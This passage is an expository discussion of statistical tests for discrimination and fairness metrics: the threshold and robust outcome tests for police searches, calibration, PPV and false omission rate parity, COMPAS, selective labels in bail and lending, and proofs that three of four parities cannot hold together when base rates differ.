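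Adding search rates to the comparison doesn't solve the problem by itself. Simoiu and colleagues construct two imaginary situations in which the police search 71% of red drivers with a hit rate of 39%, and 64% of blue drivers with a hit rate of 44%. Benchmarking and the outcome test both indicate discrimination against red drivers. This is correct in the first situation, where the cut-off is 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. In the second, the cut-off is still 30% for red drivers but 25% for blue drivers, so the police are discriminating against blue drivers.

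The difference is that in the second situation it is easier to tell which blue drivers are guilty. Simoiu and colleagues think this could easily happen in reality. For example, innocent members of a minority who expect unfair treatment may act nervously, which makes them harder to distinguish from the guilty.

### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues therefore try to estimate the cut-offs themselves. Their threshold test models each stop in three steps. First, the officer sees a driver whose chance of carrying contraband is drawn from a distribution specific to the driver's race and the department. The officer then searches the driver if this chance reaches the department's cut-off for that race. Finally, the search finds contraband with that same probability.

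For each race in each department, there are three unknowns: the cut-off, the average chance, and how tightly drivers cluster around the average. The data supply only two figures, the search rate and the hit rate. With four races and 100 departments, this makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 observed rates. Simoiu and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that race and department contribute separately to each distribution:

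$$\phi_{rd} = \text{logit}^{-1}(\phi_r + \phi_d), \quad \lambda_{rd} = \exp(\lambda_r + \lambda_d)$$

Here φ is the average chance and λ measures the clustering, for race r and department d. The inverse logit function keeps the average between 0 and 1. The distributions now need only 206 parameters, which makes 606 unknowns with the 400 cut-offs. The model also uses statewide patterns to make the estimates more stable for departments with few stops.

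The resulting cut-offs, averaged over departments, were:

| Drivers | Cut-off, all searches | 95% interval | Cut-off, probable-cause searches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15% | 14–16% | 40% |
| Asian | 13% | 11–16% | 38% |
| Black | 7% | 3–10% | 8% |
| Hispanic | 6% | 5–8% | 21% |

The police seem to have searched Black drivers on about half as much suspicion as white drivers, a much larger difference than the hit rates of 29% and 32% suggest. For Asian drivers, the apparent discrimination in the outcome test largely disappears.

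The last column shows the results of a check for an innocent explanation of the gap. Officers may legally search some people, such as those on probation, on weaker grounds, and more of these people might be Black or Hispanic. Simoiu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only searches that require probable cause, a higher legal standard. All the cut-offs rose, but the gap remained. They also replaced race with the day of the week and then with the season, and found only small differences, as expected if the test works.

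Police in Raleigh searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of the searches of Black drivers and 13% of the searches of white drivers. The outcome test suggests that the police were biased against white drivers, because the hit rate was lower for them. The threshold test gives a cut-off of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests bias against Black drivers.

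Simoiu and colleagues trust the threshold test here. One reason is that stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search based on an officer seeing suspected contraband, and such searches succeeded 52% of the time statewide. A few easy cases like these can raise the hit rate even if the cut-off is low. This explanation is good, but their argument that bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research is weaker, because it relies on what they already expected to find.

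The test is also limited because the records don't include which offence the officer suspected. If officers search on weaker grounds when they suspect cocaine than when they suspect marijuana, and suspect cocaine more often when the driver is Black or Hispanic, the estimated cut-offs could differ between groups without discrimination in the sense the test measures. That could still involve prejudice, however, if the officers' suspicions about cocaine have no basis.

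### Later tests

*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) presents a version of the test that runs more than a hundred times faster, so it is practical for much larger datasets. Pierson and colleagues also combined search rates and hit rates in their study of state patrols, and again found a lower threshold for searching Black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers.

In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) object that the results of the threshold test, which Goel helped to devise, are sensitive to the exact form of the model, and that the data alone don't determine the estimates. They propose a simpler rule, the robust outcome test, which indicates discrimination only when benchmarking and the outcome test both do. For searches, this happens when the police search a group more often but find contraband less often.

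The rule is reliable provided that, among drivers with the same chance of carrying contraband, the share who belong to a given group either steadily rises or steadily falls as that chance increases. Roughly, one group must look more suspicious than the other across the whole range of chances.

To see why this helps, suppose that the police search Group 1 more often than Group 2 but with a lower hit rate. If Group 1 is the more suspicious group, its hit rate would be higher than Group 2's at a common cut-off, and higher still if Group 1 had a higher cut-off, so its lower hit rate implies that its cut-off is lower. If Group 1 is the less suspicious group, the police would search it less often at a common cut-off, and less often still if it had a higher one, so its higher search rate implies that its cut-off is lower.

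The rule indicates discrimination against Black and Hispanic drivers in the statewide figures for North Carolina, but it is inconclusive for Asian drivers. It is also inconclusive for Black drivers in Raleigh, because the two tests disagree there.

Gaebler and Goel also applied the robust test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 agencies in California. The ordinary outcome test indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the large agencies, while the robust test gave consistent evidence of discrimination against Black and Hispanic people.

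If the condition fails, both tests can agree and still be wrong. This happens in the second of Simoiu and colleagues' imaginary situations, because the two groups differ in how easily officers can tell the guilty from the innocent. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions, though they had to estimate people's risks from incomplete records. For example, they could see repayments only for people who had received loans.

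A search shows whether a driver had contraband, but some decisions don't reveal the outcome. Awarding disability insurance, for example, doesn't show whether the applicant was unable to work. In *Outcome Tests and Screening Errors*, Low and Pistaferri (2025) study these awards and stress that researchers need independent data on applicants' true condition. They also find that tests like Becker's may fail to detect discrimination.

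If we compare PPVs to find a double standard, a gap is a clue to follow up with better tests. That purpose gives little reason to require PPV parity itself, because a double standard doesn't always produce a gap, and a gap can arise without one.

### Calibration

A single cut-off is a single standard only if the estimates mean the same in every group. If a bank's scores underestimate how often women repay, a cut-off of 0.7 for everyone is in effect a stricter standard for women, even if nobody intends it. Calibration within groups rules this out. For every score s and any two groups a and b, it requires

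$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=b) = s$$

With calibrated scores, the PPV is a weighted average of the scores above the cut-off:

$$\text{PPV}_a = \sum_{s \ge t} s \cdot P(S=s \mid S \ge t, A=a)$$

Calibration doesn't fix the weights, which is why PPVs can differ even when the scores are calibrated.

PPV parity can also hold without calibration. Suppose that a bank approves 100 applicants with a score of 0.6 and 100 with a score of 0.8 in each group. In one group, 60 and 80 of them repay, as the scores predict. In the other, 70 repay at each score. The PPV is 70% in both groups, but in the second group applicants with the higher score are no more likely to repay.

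Calibration and PPV parity are most closely related when there are only two scores, one on each side of the cut-off. Having the same outcome rate across groups at each score is then equivalent to sufficiency, which includes PPV parity.

Which of the two matters more depends partly on what people get to see. Suppose the racing company estimates every client's risk correctly and recommends racing to anyone with at least a 99.5% chance of survival. If most of the women it approves are just above this cut-off and most of the men are far above it, 99.6% of the women and 99.9% of the men may survive. The company has used one standard and its estimates are calibrated, so the women have no complaint under the outcome test's rationale. But among clients who hear only that the company recommends racing, the women still face, on average, four times the men's risk of dying.

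The company could fix this by telling each client their own risk, without changing any recommendations. A woman and a man who heard the same number would then face the same risk, and neither would need to rely on the average for their group.

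## When should people who are passed over be equally likely to have been passed over wrongly?

FOR parity requires that among people with D=0, the share with Y=1 is the same in every group. Suppose an emergency department admits some patients (D=1) and sends the rest home (D=0), and Y=1 means a patient is seriously ill. The false omission rate is then the share of patients sent home who are seriously ill.

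Researchers have studied false omission rate (FOR) parity less than the other three metrics. When Jiang and Dobriban tried to enforce it together with TPR and PPV parity in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), they found no earlier method that supported the combination as released. They included FOR parity because a wrong negative prediction may go undetected, and one group may suffer more of these errors than another.

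### All-clears and refusals

In fair equality of chances, FOR parity follows if the outcome is the benefit, the decision is the justifier and only D=0 is relevant. With separate utilities for each combination of decision and outcome, the average benefit among people in group a who are passed over is

$$E(U \mid D=0, A=a) = w_{00} + (w_{01} - w_{00}) \, \text{FOR}_a$$

For a patient, going home seriously ill (w₀₁) is far worse than going home healthy (w₀₀). The group with the higher false omission rate therefore fares worse after being sent home.

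It makes sense here to treat the decision as the source of a claim. Patients who are told they can go home will probably wait longer before they seek help again, so they rely on the hospital as clients of the Formula 1 company rely on its recommendation to race. Unequal errors are also more serious among patients sent home (D=0) than among admitted patients, though they matter in both groups. If the hospital admits a healthy patient, further tests will probably reveal the mistake, but nobody examines a patient who has gone home.

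The argument is weaker when D=0 is a refusal. A rejected loan applicant doesn't rely on the bank's judgement that they would default. But they can demand that the bank have equally good grounds for refusing people in every group. This is the outcome test's reasoning applied to refusals, and infra-marginality weakens it in the same way.

A child-protection agency that closes a report without a visit falls in between. The child isn't relying on the agency's judgement, but if that judgement is wrong, it may be a long time before anyone looks at the case again.

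### Who has the complaint?

TPR parity and FOR parity count the same false negatives, and *Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing models used in public policy, lists both the false negative rate (FNR) and the FOR. The two are related by

$$\text{FOR}_a = \text{FNR}_a \times \frac{\text{number with } Y=1}{\text{number with } D=0}$$

In the loan example, the FNR is 20% in both groups, but the FOR is 33.3% in Group 1 and 8.8% in Group 2, because Group 1 has twice as many good applicants and far fewer refusals.

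If we use the TPR, only the good applicants could complain, and those in Group 1 have no grounds to, since they were as likely to get a loan as those in Group 2. If we use the FOR, all the refused applicants in Group 1 could complain. But 240 of these 360 people would have defaulted, and it is hard to see how the bank wronged them by also refusing 120 people who would have repaid. The FOR is still useful to the bank, because it shows that a second look at the refused files would find many more good applicants in Group 1.

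For patients, the FOR matters more. Here is an invented example in which a hospital admits 90% of the seriously ill patients and 10% of the others in both groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Seriously ill | 200 | 50 |
| Seriously ill but sent home | 20 | 5 |
| All patients sent home | 740 | 860 |
| FOR | 2.7% | 0.6% |

The hospital satisfies separation. But patients don't know whether they are seriously ill, only that the hospital sent them home, and those sent home from Group 1 are more than four times as likely to be seriously ill as those sent home from the other group. The hospital may not be at fault. For example, people in Group 1 may lack insurance and so come only when they feel very unwell. The hospital could still reduce the harm without changing any admissions, perhaps by phoning patients the day after it sends them home.

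The gap in this example is only about two percentage points, and FOR gaps are often small. Baumann and colleagues show that a group's PPV and FOR lie on opposite sides of its base rate. If the people a hospital admits from each group are more often ill than those it sends home, each group's FOR is below its base rate. For a disease that affects at most 1% of each group, the gap then can't exceed one percentage point, so a tolerance of several points would never reveal a problem, but a limit on the ratio of the FORs could.

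### COMPAS by both counts

In ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, the false negative rate was higher for white defendants, but the false omission rate was higher for Black defendants. White reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to get a low-risk label. Among defendants with that label, 35% of Black defendants were arrested again, compared with 29% of white defendants.

It isn't obvious who could complain about the second gap. Black defendants with a low-risk label got the label they wanted, and their higher rate of new arrests suggests, if anything, that they got it more easily. The people around them mainly bear the undetected danger. This is a real concern, but fair equality of chances compares only the people the court makes decisions about, so it doesn't cover potential victims.

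The error in ProPublica's dataset affects these figures too, since *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* finds that the extra reoffenders distort negative as well as positive predictive values. If the excess was spread evenly across races and labels, the corrected FORs would be about 27% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants, which is only a slightly smaller gap.

### Does FOR parity behave like the other metrics?

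Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Enough*, asked whether fairness metrics measure different things. They took 26 classifier metrics from an IBM toolkit and calculated them on seven datasets, including COMPAS, German credit records and Titanic passengers. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary logistic regression and two models designed to reduce bias, and repeated this on 25 splits of the data. They then grouped the metrics by how strongly their values were correlated, whether positively or negatively.

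The 26 metrics formed seven clusters. TPR and FPR gaps were in the same cluster, along with gaps in the overall rate of positive decisions, because lowering the cut-off for one group raises both its TPR and its FPR. The two halves of sufficiency were in different clusters. Gaps in the false discovery rate, the complement of the PPV, formed their own cluster, while FOR gaps were grouped with gaps in the overall error rate.

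Whether the ordinary model counted as unfair also depended on the metric. Its TPR gap exceeded the toolkit's tolerance of ten percentage points on five of the seven datasets, its FOR gap on three and its false discovery rate gap on one.

One of the bias-reducing methods, reweighing, gives some training examples more weight than others to balance the groups. On the COMPAS data, it changed the typical gaps as follows:

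| Gap between groups, in percentage points | Ordinary model | After reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 27 | less than 1 |
| FPR | 19 | 1 |
| False discovery rate | 4 | 14 |
| FOR | 7 | 11 |

Jiang and Dobriban found something similar when they trained a neural network on COMPAS data. At first, the groups' FORs differed by only 3 points and their TPRs by 27. After they reduced the gaps in TPR, FPR, PPV and the overall rate of positive decisions to between 3 and 7 points, the FOR gap had grown to 15 points. An auditor who checks only the metrics that a developer has tried to equalise could easily miss this increase.

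The clusters themselves are weaker evidence. The German data cover 1,000 people, and the ordinary model approved about 95% of them, so a test set of 200 contained only about 11 refusals, divided between men and women. After reweighing, there were about five refusals, the typical FOR gap was 50 points, and the middle half of the results spanned 67 points. A metric that depends on a handful of people won't correlate closely with many other metrics, whatever it measures. Majumder and colleagues also warn that their clusters depend on the models they chose and on how similar two metrics had to be to be grouped together.

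The study also codes Y=1 as the favourable outcome in all seven datasets, such as not reoffending or not having heart disease, so D=0 is always an unfavourable prediction. On the COMPAS data, FOR is therefore the share of people predicted to reoffend who did not. The share of patients told that their hearts are healthy who in fact have heart disease is the false discovery rate. The FOR results therefore give no direct evidence about all-clears, where the moral case for FOR parity is strongest.

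### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank sees repayments only from its borrowers, so it can calculate the PPV from its own records but none of the other three rates. A court that detains some defendants before trial sees reoffending only among those it releases, so it can calculate only the FOR. The TPR and FPR require outcomes both for people who received a positive decision and for people who received a negative one. Researchers call this lack of outcomes for one group the selective labels problem.

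ProPublica could calculate all four rates because its D was a label, and a defendant labelled high-risk may still go free. Hospitals can find out more than banks about the people they wrongly pass over, because some of the patients they wrongly send home will come back. Others may go to another hospital or die at home.

The metric that seems morally appropriate often can't be measured from the available records. Baumann and Heitz recommend FPR parity for detention, but a court can't check it without knowing which detained defendants would have stayed out of trouble. Even the outcomes that courts see depend on the courts' own decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that defendants who post bail have a financial incentive to appear for trial, so their behaviour may not show what they would have done without that incentive.

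In the loan example, the bank's records for Group 1 contain 480 repaid loans, 160 defaults and 360 refusals. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, the TPR is 100%. If all of them would have, it is 480 out of 840, or 57%. For Group 2, the range is 26% to 100%. These ranges are too wide to test whether the two groups have equal TPRs.

But the bank is missing only one number per group. If it knew that Group 1's base rate was 60%, it could infer that 600 applicants would repay and subtract the 480 who did. That would leave 120 false negatives, and the bank could then calculate all four rates.

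### Lenient and strict judges

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimated this missing number for bail decisions in New York City, using 595,186 cases from 2008 to 2013. The courts had assigned the cases to 268 judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released many more than others. Here Y=1 means that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime if released.

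If one judge had released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the base rate. No judge did, so Arnold and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among released defendants against each judge's release rate, separately for each race, and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%. This gave base rates of 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.

They then tested an algorithm that predicts misconduct without using race. It recommended releasing the 73% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, which was also the share that the judges released. Using the same kind of extrapolation, they estimated how many defendants would both get a release recommendation and commit misconduct. The last two rows of this table follow from their estimates:

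| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct (base rate) | 43.6% | 34.6% |
| Would commit misconduct and get a release recommendation | 21.3% | 22.6% |
| FNR | 49% | 65% |
| FOR | about 31% | about 29% |

As in Broward County, the false negative rate is higher for white defendants and the false omission rate is higher for Black defendants, though the gap in false omission rates is small here.

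The main finding is a violation of separation. On average, the algorithm recommended release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Most of this difference came from people who would commit misconduct. Among those who would not, the racial gap was too small to distinguish from zero, so a test of FPR parity alone could have missed the difference. The difference is a problem only if unequal leniency towards future offenders is unfair, a premise Baumann and Heitz reject.

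When Arnold and colleagues used only the released defendants, their estimate was just 1.2 points lower. Selective labels made little difference here, probably in part because the judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants. A bank that refuses most applicants can observe repayment for only a minority of them.

The estimates depend on an assumption about how the curve continues beyond the most lenient judges. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) avoids that assumption by calculating upper and lower bounds on the racial disparity from the New York data.

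Estimates like these can also improve an algorithm. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), a conventional algorithm trained on released defendants gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, partly because Black defendants were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. The economists adjusted each input to remove such differences and used the variation between judges to correct for the missing outcomes. This eliminated the gap in scores and reduced the mean squared error of the predictions by 12.1%.

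### Other remedies and their limits

An earlier method, contraction, also compares judges. It starts with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, and has an algorithm choose some of them to detain until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. Researchers can then compare how many of the remaining defendants reoffended with how many of those released by the stricter judge did. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) recounts that researchers used contraction to show that algorithms can do better than some judges at reducing reoffending.

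Contraction can only test an algorithm that is stricter than the people who made the original decisions. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty from work for a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when an AI system would have refused someone whom a loan officer had approved, but there were no such records when the system would have approved someone whom the officer had refused. Uncertainty about such a system's performance grows with the share of applicants whom it would approve and the officer refused.

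A randomised trial can get around part of the problem. Suppose a lender gives its officers an AI recommendation for a random half of the applications. Roughly the same number of applicants would repay in each half, though nobody knows that number. If the officers make 5% more repaid loans in the half with recommendations, their TPR must be about 5% higher there too. D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues use this idea to compare human decisions with and without AI help. A lender that ran the comparison separately for each group would learn how the AI changes the groups' TPRs relative to each other, but not whether the TPRs were equal to begin with.

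None of this helps much with people whom nearly every decision maker would turn down. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for missing data fail here, because they assume that every kind of case has a reasonable chance of being observed. One alternative is to trust the experts where they agree. If loan officers consistently refuse a certain kind of applicant, researchers record that those applicants would have defaulted.

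This is reasonable if the officers are right. But if they all share a prejudice against one group, the method records that group's wrongly refused members as defaulters, so it doesn't count them as false negatives. The group's measured TPR rises and its measured FOR falls, so the officers' decisions look fairer the more consistently they apply the prejudice.

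## Which of the four can hold at the same time?

The bank in the loan example meets TPR parity and PPV parity but fails the other two. In that example, 60% of Group 1 would repay, but only 30% of Group 2. When base rates differ like this, any two of the four parities can hold together, but three can't unless there are no false positives or no false negatives.

### How a decision changes the odds

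The algebra is easiest with odds. A group's base odds, o, are the number of people with Y=1 for each person with Y=0, so they are 600/400 = 1.5 in Group 1 and 300/700 = 0.43 in Group 2. Among people with D=1, the corresponding odds are the number of true positives for each false positive. The true positives are the TPR times the number of people with Y=1, and the false positives are the FPR times the number with Y=0. Therefore

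$$\frac{PPV}{1-PPV} = \frac{TPR}{FPR} \times o$$

The same reasoning for people with D=0 gives

$$\frac{FOR}{1-FOR} = \frac{1-TPR}{1-FPR} \times o$$

In Group 1, TPR/FPR is 80/40 = 2, so the odds of repayment double from 1.5 in the whole group to 3 among approved applicants, which is a PPV of 75%. In Group 2, TPR/FPR is 7, and the odds rise from 0.43 in the whole group to 3 among approved applicants, so the PPV is also 75%.

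### Why separation and sufficiency conflict

Under separation, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, so a given decision multiplies both groups' odds of a positive outcome by the same number. If the odds differ before the decision, they differ after it, so PPV parity and FOR parity both fail.

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) explained the COMPAS dispute by solving the first equation for the FPR. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, or odds of about 1.04 and 0.64. Any tool with equal PPVs for the two groups must therefore have a TPR/FPR ratio about 1.6 times as high for white defendants as for Black defendants, so the groups can't have both the same TPR and the same FPR.

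The conflict disappears if false positives never occur, as *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) mentions. Suppose the bank lends to half of the reliable applicants in each group and to no one who would default. Then the TPR is 50%, the FPR is zero and the PPV is 100% in both groups. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) allows only perfect prediction as an exception, which is too narrow, since this bank achieves all three parities while missing half of its reliable applicants. The bank still fails FOR parity, because 43% of the people it refuses in Group 1 would have repaid, compared with 18% in Group 2.

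Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They require calibration within each group, and they also require that people with Y=1 have the same average score in both groups, and likewise people with Y=0. Call these two averages y and x. If scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p, so

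$$p\,y + (1-p)\,x = p, \quad \text{which means} \quad x = o\,(1-y)$$

If o differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy this equation in both only when y=1 and x=0. Everyone with Y=1 then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

The result also covers yes-or-no decisions, because one can treat the PPV as the score of everyone with D=1 and the FOR as the score of everyone with D=0. Full separation and full sufficiency can therefore both hold only if base rates are equal or the decision maker never errs.

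### Any two can hold

A group's confusion matrix consists of four shares that add up to one, so three numbers describe it. One is the base rate, which the decision maker can't choose. That leaves two numbers free, so two of the four metrics can match across groups whose base rates differ. In each group, the base rate and those two metrics then determine the other two.

The table gives one invented example for each pair, with base rates of 60% in Group 1 and 30% in Group 2:

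| Equal in both groups | Different in Groups 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| TPR 80%, FPR 20% | PPV 86% and 63%, FOR 27% and 10% |
| TPR 80%, PPV 75% | FPR 40% and 11%, FOR 33% and 9% |
| TPR 90%, FOR 20% | FPR 40% and 83%, PPV 77% and 32% |
| FPR 10%, PPV 75% | TPR 20% and 70%, FOR 57% and 13% |
| FPR 20%, FOR 10% | TPR 94% and 79%, PPV 88% and 63% |
| PPV 75%, FOR 20% | TPR 91% and 45%, FPR 45% and 6% |

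Some of these pairs are much less attractive than others. In the fourth row, the bank approves 160 of 1,000 applicants in Group 1 and 280 of 1,000 in Group 2, although twice as many people in Group 1 would repay. The third row has the same problem, with 700 approvals in Group 1 and 850 in Group 2. The pattern holds whenever the base rates differ. If the FPR and the PPV are both equal, the group with the higher base odds must have a proportionally lower TPR. If the TPR and the FOR are both equal, that group must have a proportionally higher true negative rate.

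Of these pairs, Garg and colleagues discuss the one in the second row. They point out that it requires different FPRs, and that the difference may be too large for some applications if the base rates are far apart. The pair also requires the ratio of false negatives to false positives to be the same across groups, as it is in the original loan table (120 to 160 and 60 to 80).

### Any three force equal base rates

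Two of the four possible triples include both TPR and FPR parity (separation), so the argument above already covers them. The triple of TPR, PPV and FOR is less obvious.

Suppose the TPR, PPV and FOR are all equal across the groups, the bank makes both kinds of error, and it approves at least some reliable applicants. Group 1 has the higher base odds. By the first equation, equal TPRs and equal PPVs require the FPR to be proportional to the base odds, so the FPR must be higher in Group 1. By the second, equal TPRs and equal FORs require 1 − FPR to be proportional to the base odds, so the FPR must be lower in Group 1. This is a contradiction, so the three can't all be equal under these conditions.

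One can also calculate the base odds directly. Write Q for the odds behind the PPV and R for the odds behind the FOR. The two equations give FPR = TPR × o/Q and 1 − FPR = (1 − TPR) × o/R. Adding them makes the FPR disappear:

$$o = \frac{1}{\dfrac{TPR}{Q} + \dfrac{1-TPR}{R}}$$

The right-hand side contains only the three rates, so groups that share them also share a base rate.

In the loan table, the TPR is 0.8 and Q is 3 in both groups. In Group 1, R is 120/240 = 0.5, and the formula correctly gives base odds of 1.5. In Group 2, R is 60/620, or about 0.097, and the formula correctly gives 0.43. Since the TPR and Q are the same in both groups, only a difference in the FOR can account for the difference in base rates.

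To raise Group 2's FOR to Group 1's 33.3% without changing its TPR, the bank would have to refuse only 120 of the 700 Group 2 applicants who would default, instead of 620. The group would then receive 580 bad loans instead of 80, and its PPV would fall from 75% to 29%.

The exception for this triple is a bank that never refuses a reliable applicant. It could lend to all 600 reliable applicants in Group 1 along with 200 who default, and to all 300 in Group 2 along with 100 who default. The TPR is then 100%, the PPV 75% and the FOR zero in both groups. The proof for the last triple, FPR, PPV and FOR, is the same with the codes for both D and Y reversed. The exception there is a bank that never lends to a defaulter.

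In *Maximal Fairness*, Defrance and De Bie (2023) checked every combination of seven metrics: the four discussed here, demographic parity, equal accuracy, and an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives. All pairs are possible, but only five of the 35 triples are, and none of those five consists of three of the four metrics discussed here. They count a combination as possible only if every cell of the confusion matrix can still vary, which excludes cases where one kind of error never occurs. They call FOR parity "predictive equality", but the journal version, *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (2025), uses the usual names.

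A combination that is possible in their sense may not be useful. One of their five triples combines demographic parity with true positive rate parity and false positive rate parity. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, show that when base rates differ, only a random classifier can satisfy all three. For example, a bank could satisfy them by choosing among all applicants by lottery.

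### Pairs that a given model can't reach

The algebra assumes that the bank can produce any confusion matrix, but its model may not be good enough to do so. In an extreme case, suppose the files contain no useful information, so the calibrated score is 0.6 for everyone in Group 1 and 0.3 for everyone in Group 2. Whichever applicants the bank picks, about 60% of its borrowers in Group 1 and about 30% in Group 2 will repay, so it can't meet even PPV parity alone unless it lends to nobody in one of the groups.

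Canetti, Cohen and colleagues prove in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) that no general method can turn calibrated scores into decisions with equal PPVs across groups, or with equal FORs. If the scores meet certain conditions, using a separate cut-off for each group can equalise either PPV or FOR, but not both.

Achieving parity on two measures at once is even harder. Suppose the bank's model works equally well in both groups, and one cut-off gives a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in each. The PPV is then 86% in Group 1 and 63% in Group 2. To match Group 1's PPV at the same TPR, the bank would need an FPR of about 6% in Group 2, but the model's FPR at that TPR is 20%.

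The bank can achieve both TPR parity and PPV parity by making worse decisions in Group 1. For example, it could use the score for one applicant in six and give each of the others an 80% chance of a loan by lottery. The TPR would stay at 80% and the PPV would fall to 63%, so both parities would hold. But the bank would lend to 280 of the 400 would-be defaulters in Group 1, compared with 80 if it used the score for everyone. A different TPR might make parity cheaper for the bank, but if the model is equally good in both groups, no choice of cut-offs achieves both parities without some randomness.

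### Aiming at several metrics at once

Jiang and Dobriban use this kind of lottery in their method, which looks for the most accurate decisions that keep several gaps within a chosen tolerance. It works as follows:

1. Take a trained model and calculate the TPR and FPR in each group for every cut-off. Randomising between cut-offs reaches the points in between, which gives each group a region of attainable rates.
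2. Express every fairness metric in terms of TPR, FPR and the base rate. The PPV and the FOR are fractions of these, which makes the search difficult. Fix a target value, say a PPV of 70%, and require each group to be within half the tolerance of it. The constraint is then linear, and a standard solver can find the most accurate rates.
3. Repeat this for a grid of target values and keep the best result.
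4. Adjust the model's decisions to reach the chosen rates, either by mixing in a lottery or by flipping some decisions at random, while changing as few as possible.

They tested this on the COMPAS data with two groups and on ACSIncome, a dataset for predicting people's incomes, with five. In the first experiment, they tried to equalise the TPR, FPR, PPV and overall rate of positive decisions. In the second, they combined PPV parity with TPR parity and FOR parity. The gaps are the largest between any two groups, in percentage points, averaged over 50 runs:

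| | COMPAS, first experiment | ACSIncome, first experiment | ACSIncome, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Accuracy before | 68% | 79% | 78% |
| Accuracy after | 61% | 69% | 57% |
| TPR gap | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| FPR gap | 5 | 3 | 57 |
| PPV gap | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| FOR gap | 15 | 23 | 11 |

The FPR gap grew from 9 points to 57 in the second experiment, just as the FOR gap grew in the first, which left FOR out.

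Some of the gaps are slightly above the tolerance. Jiang and Dobriban count a requirement as met if the average gap is within two standard deviations of the tolerance, which is generous. They also report that the method changes only about 6% of decisions on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome in the first experiment. These figures cover only the random changes the method makes after moving the cut-offs, and changing 3% of decisions can't lower accuracy by ten points.

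The second experiment uses a tolerance of 10 points because at 5 points, often no attainable rates met all three requirements. Even at 10 points, the accuracy of 57% is poor, since predicting the more common outcome for everyone would be right at least half the time. The best possible adjustment of the same model, chosen using the test data, did no better, so the low accuracy isn't due to the method.

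Most of this loss seems to come from reducing the PPV gap. An earlier method that equalises only the TPR, run for comparison, kept accuracy at 79%. Its TPR gap of 11 points and FOR gap of 12 were about the same as the new method's, but its PPV gap was 31. The new method reduced the PPV gap to 11 points and lost 22 points of accuracy.

*Beyond incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm, FAIM, for trading off mutually exclusive fairness criteria, and suggests that it may help lenders and courts that face conflicting legal duties.

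### Why near-parity is possible

These results don't contradict the proof, which is about exact equality. The formula for the base odds is continuous, so groups with slightly different rates can have different base rates. With a tolerance of 10 points, the difference can be large:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 80% | 70% |
| PPV | 75% | 65% |
| FOR | 25% | 15% |
| Base rate | 53.6% | 32.5% |

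All three gaps are exactly 10 points, and the base rates are 21 points apart. A smaller tolerance leaves less room for imperfect prediction when base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for their own three conditions. The closer a score comes to meeting all of them, the closer the data must be to equal base rates or perfect prediction. This is consistent with the trouble Jiang and Dobriban had at a tolerance of 5 points.

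It also means that a report of near-parity on three metrics is not very informative without the tolerance and the base rates. If two groups' base rates differ by only two or three points, a mediocre model may easily meet the tolerance.

### Leaving some people undecided

Canetti and colleagues consider a bank that passes some applicants to a separate process, such as a loan officer. All four parities can hold exactly among the applicants the bank decides itself.

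Suppose each group has 600 applicants with calibrated scores of either 0.8 or 0.2. In Group 1, 400 have the high score and 200 the low one. In Group 2, 100 have the high score and 500 the low one, so the base rates are again 60% and 30%. The bank refers 300 randomly chosen high scorers from Group 1 and 300 randomly chosen low scorers from Group 2 to the loan officer. This leaves 100 high scorers and 200 low scorers in each group, with a base rate of 40%. Approving the high scorers then gives the same expected TPR, FPR, PPV and FOR in both groups.

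Deferring some decisions avoids the theorem by selecting a set of people among whom the groups have equal base rates. Canetti and colleagues tried three versions on the COMPAS data: deferring decisions only for white defendants, only for Black defendants, or for the same share of each group.

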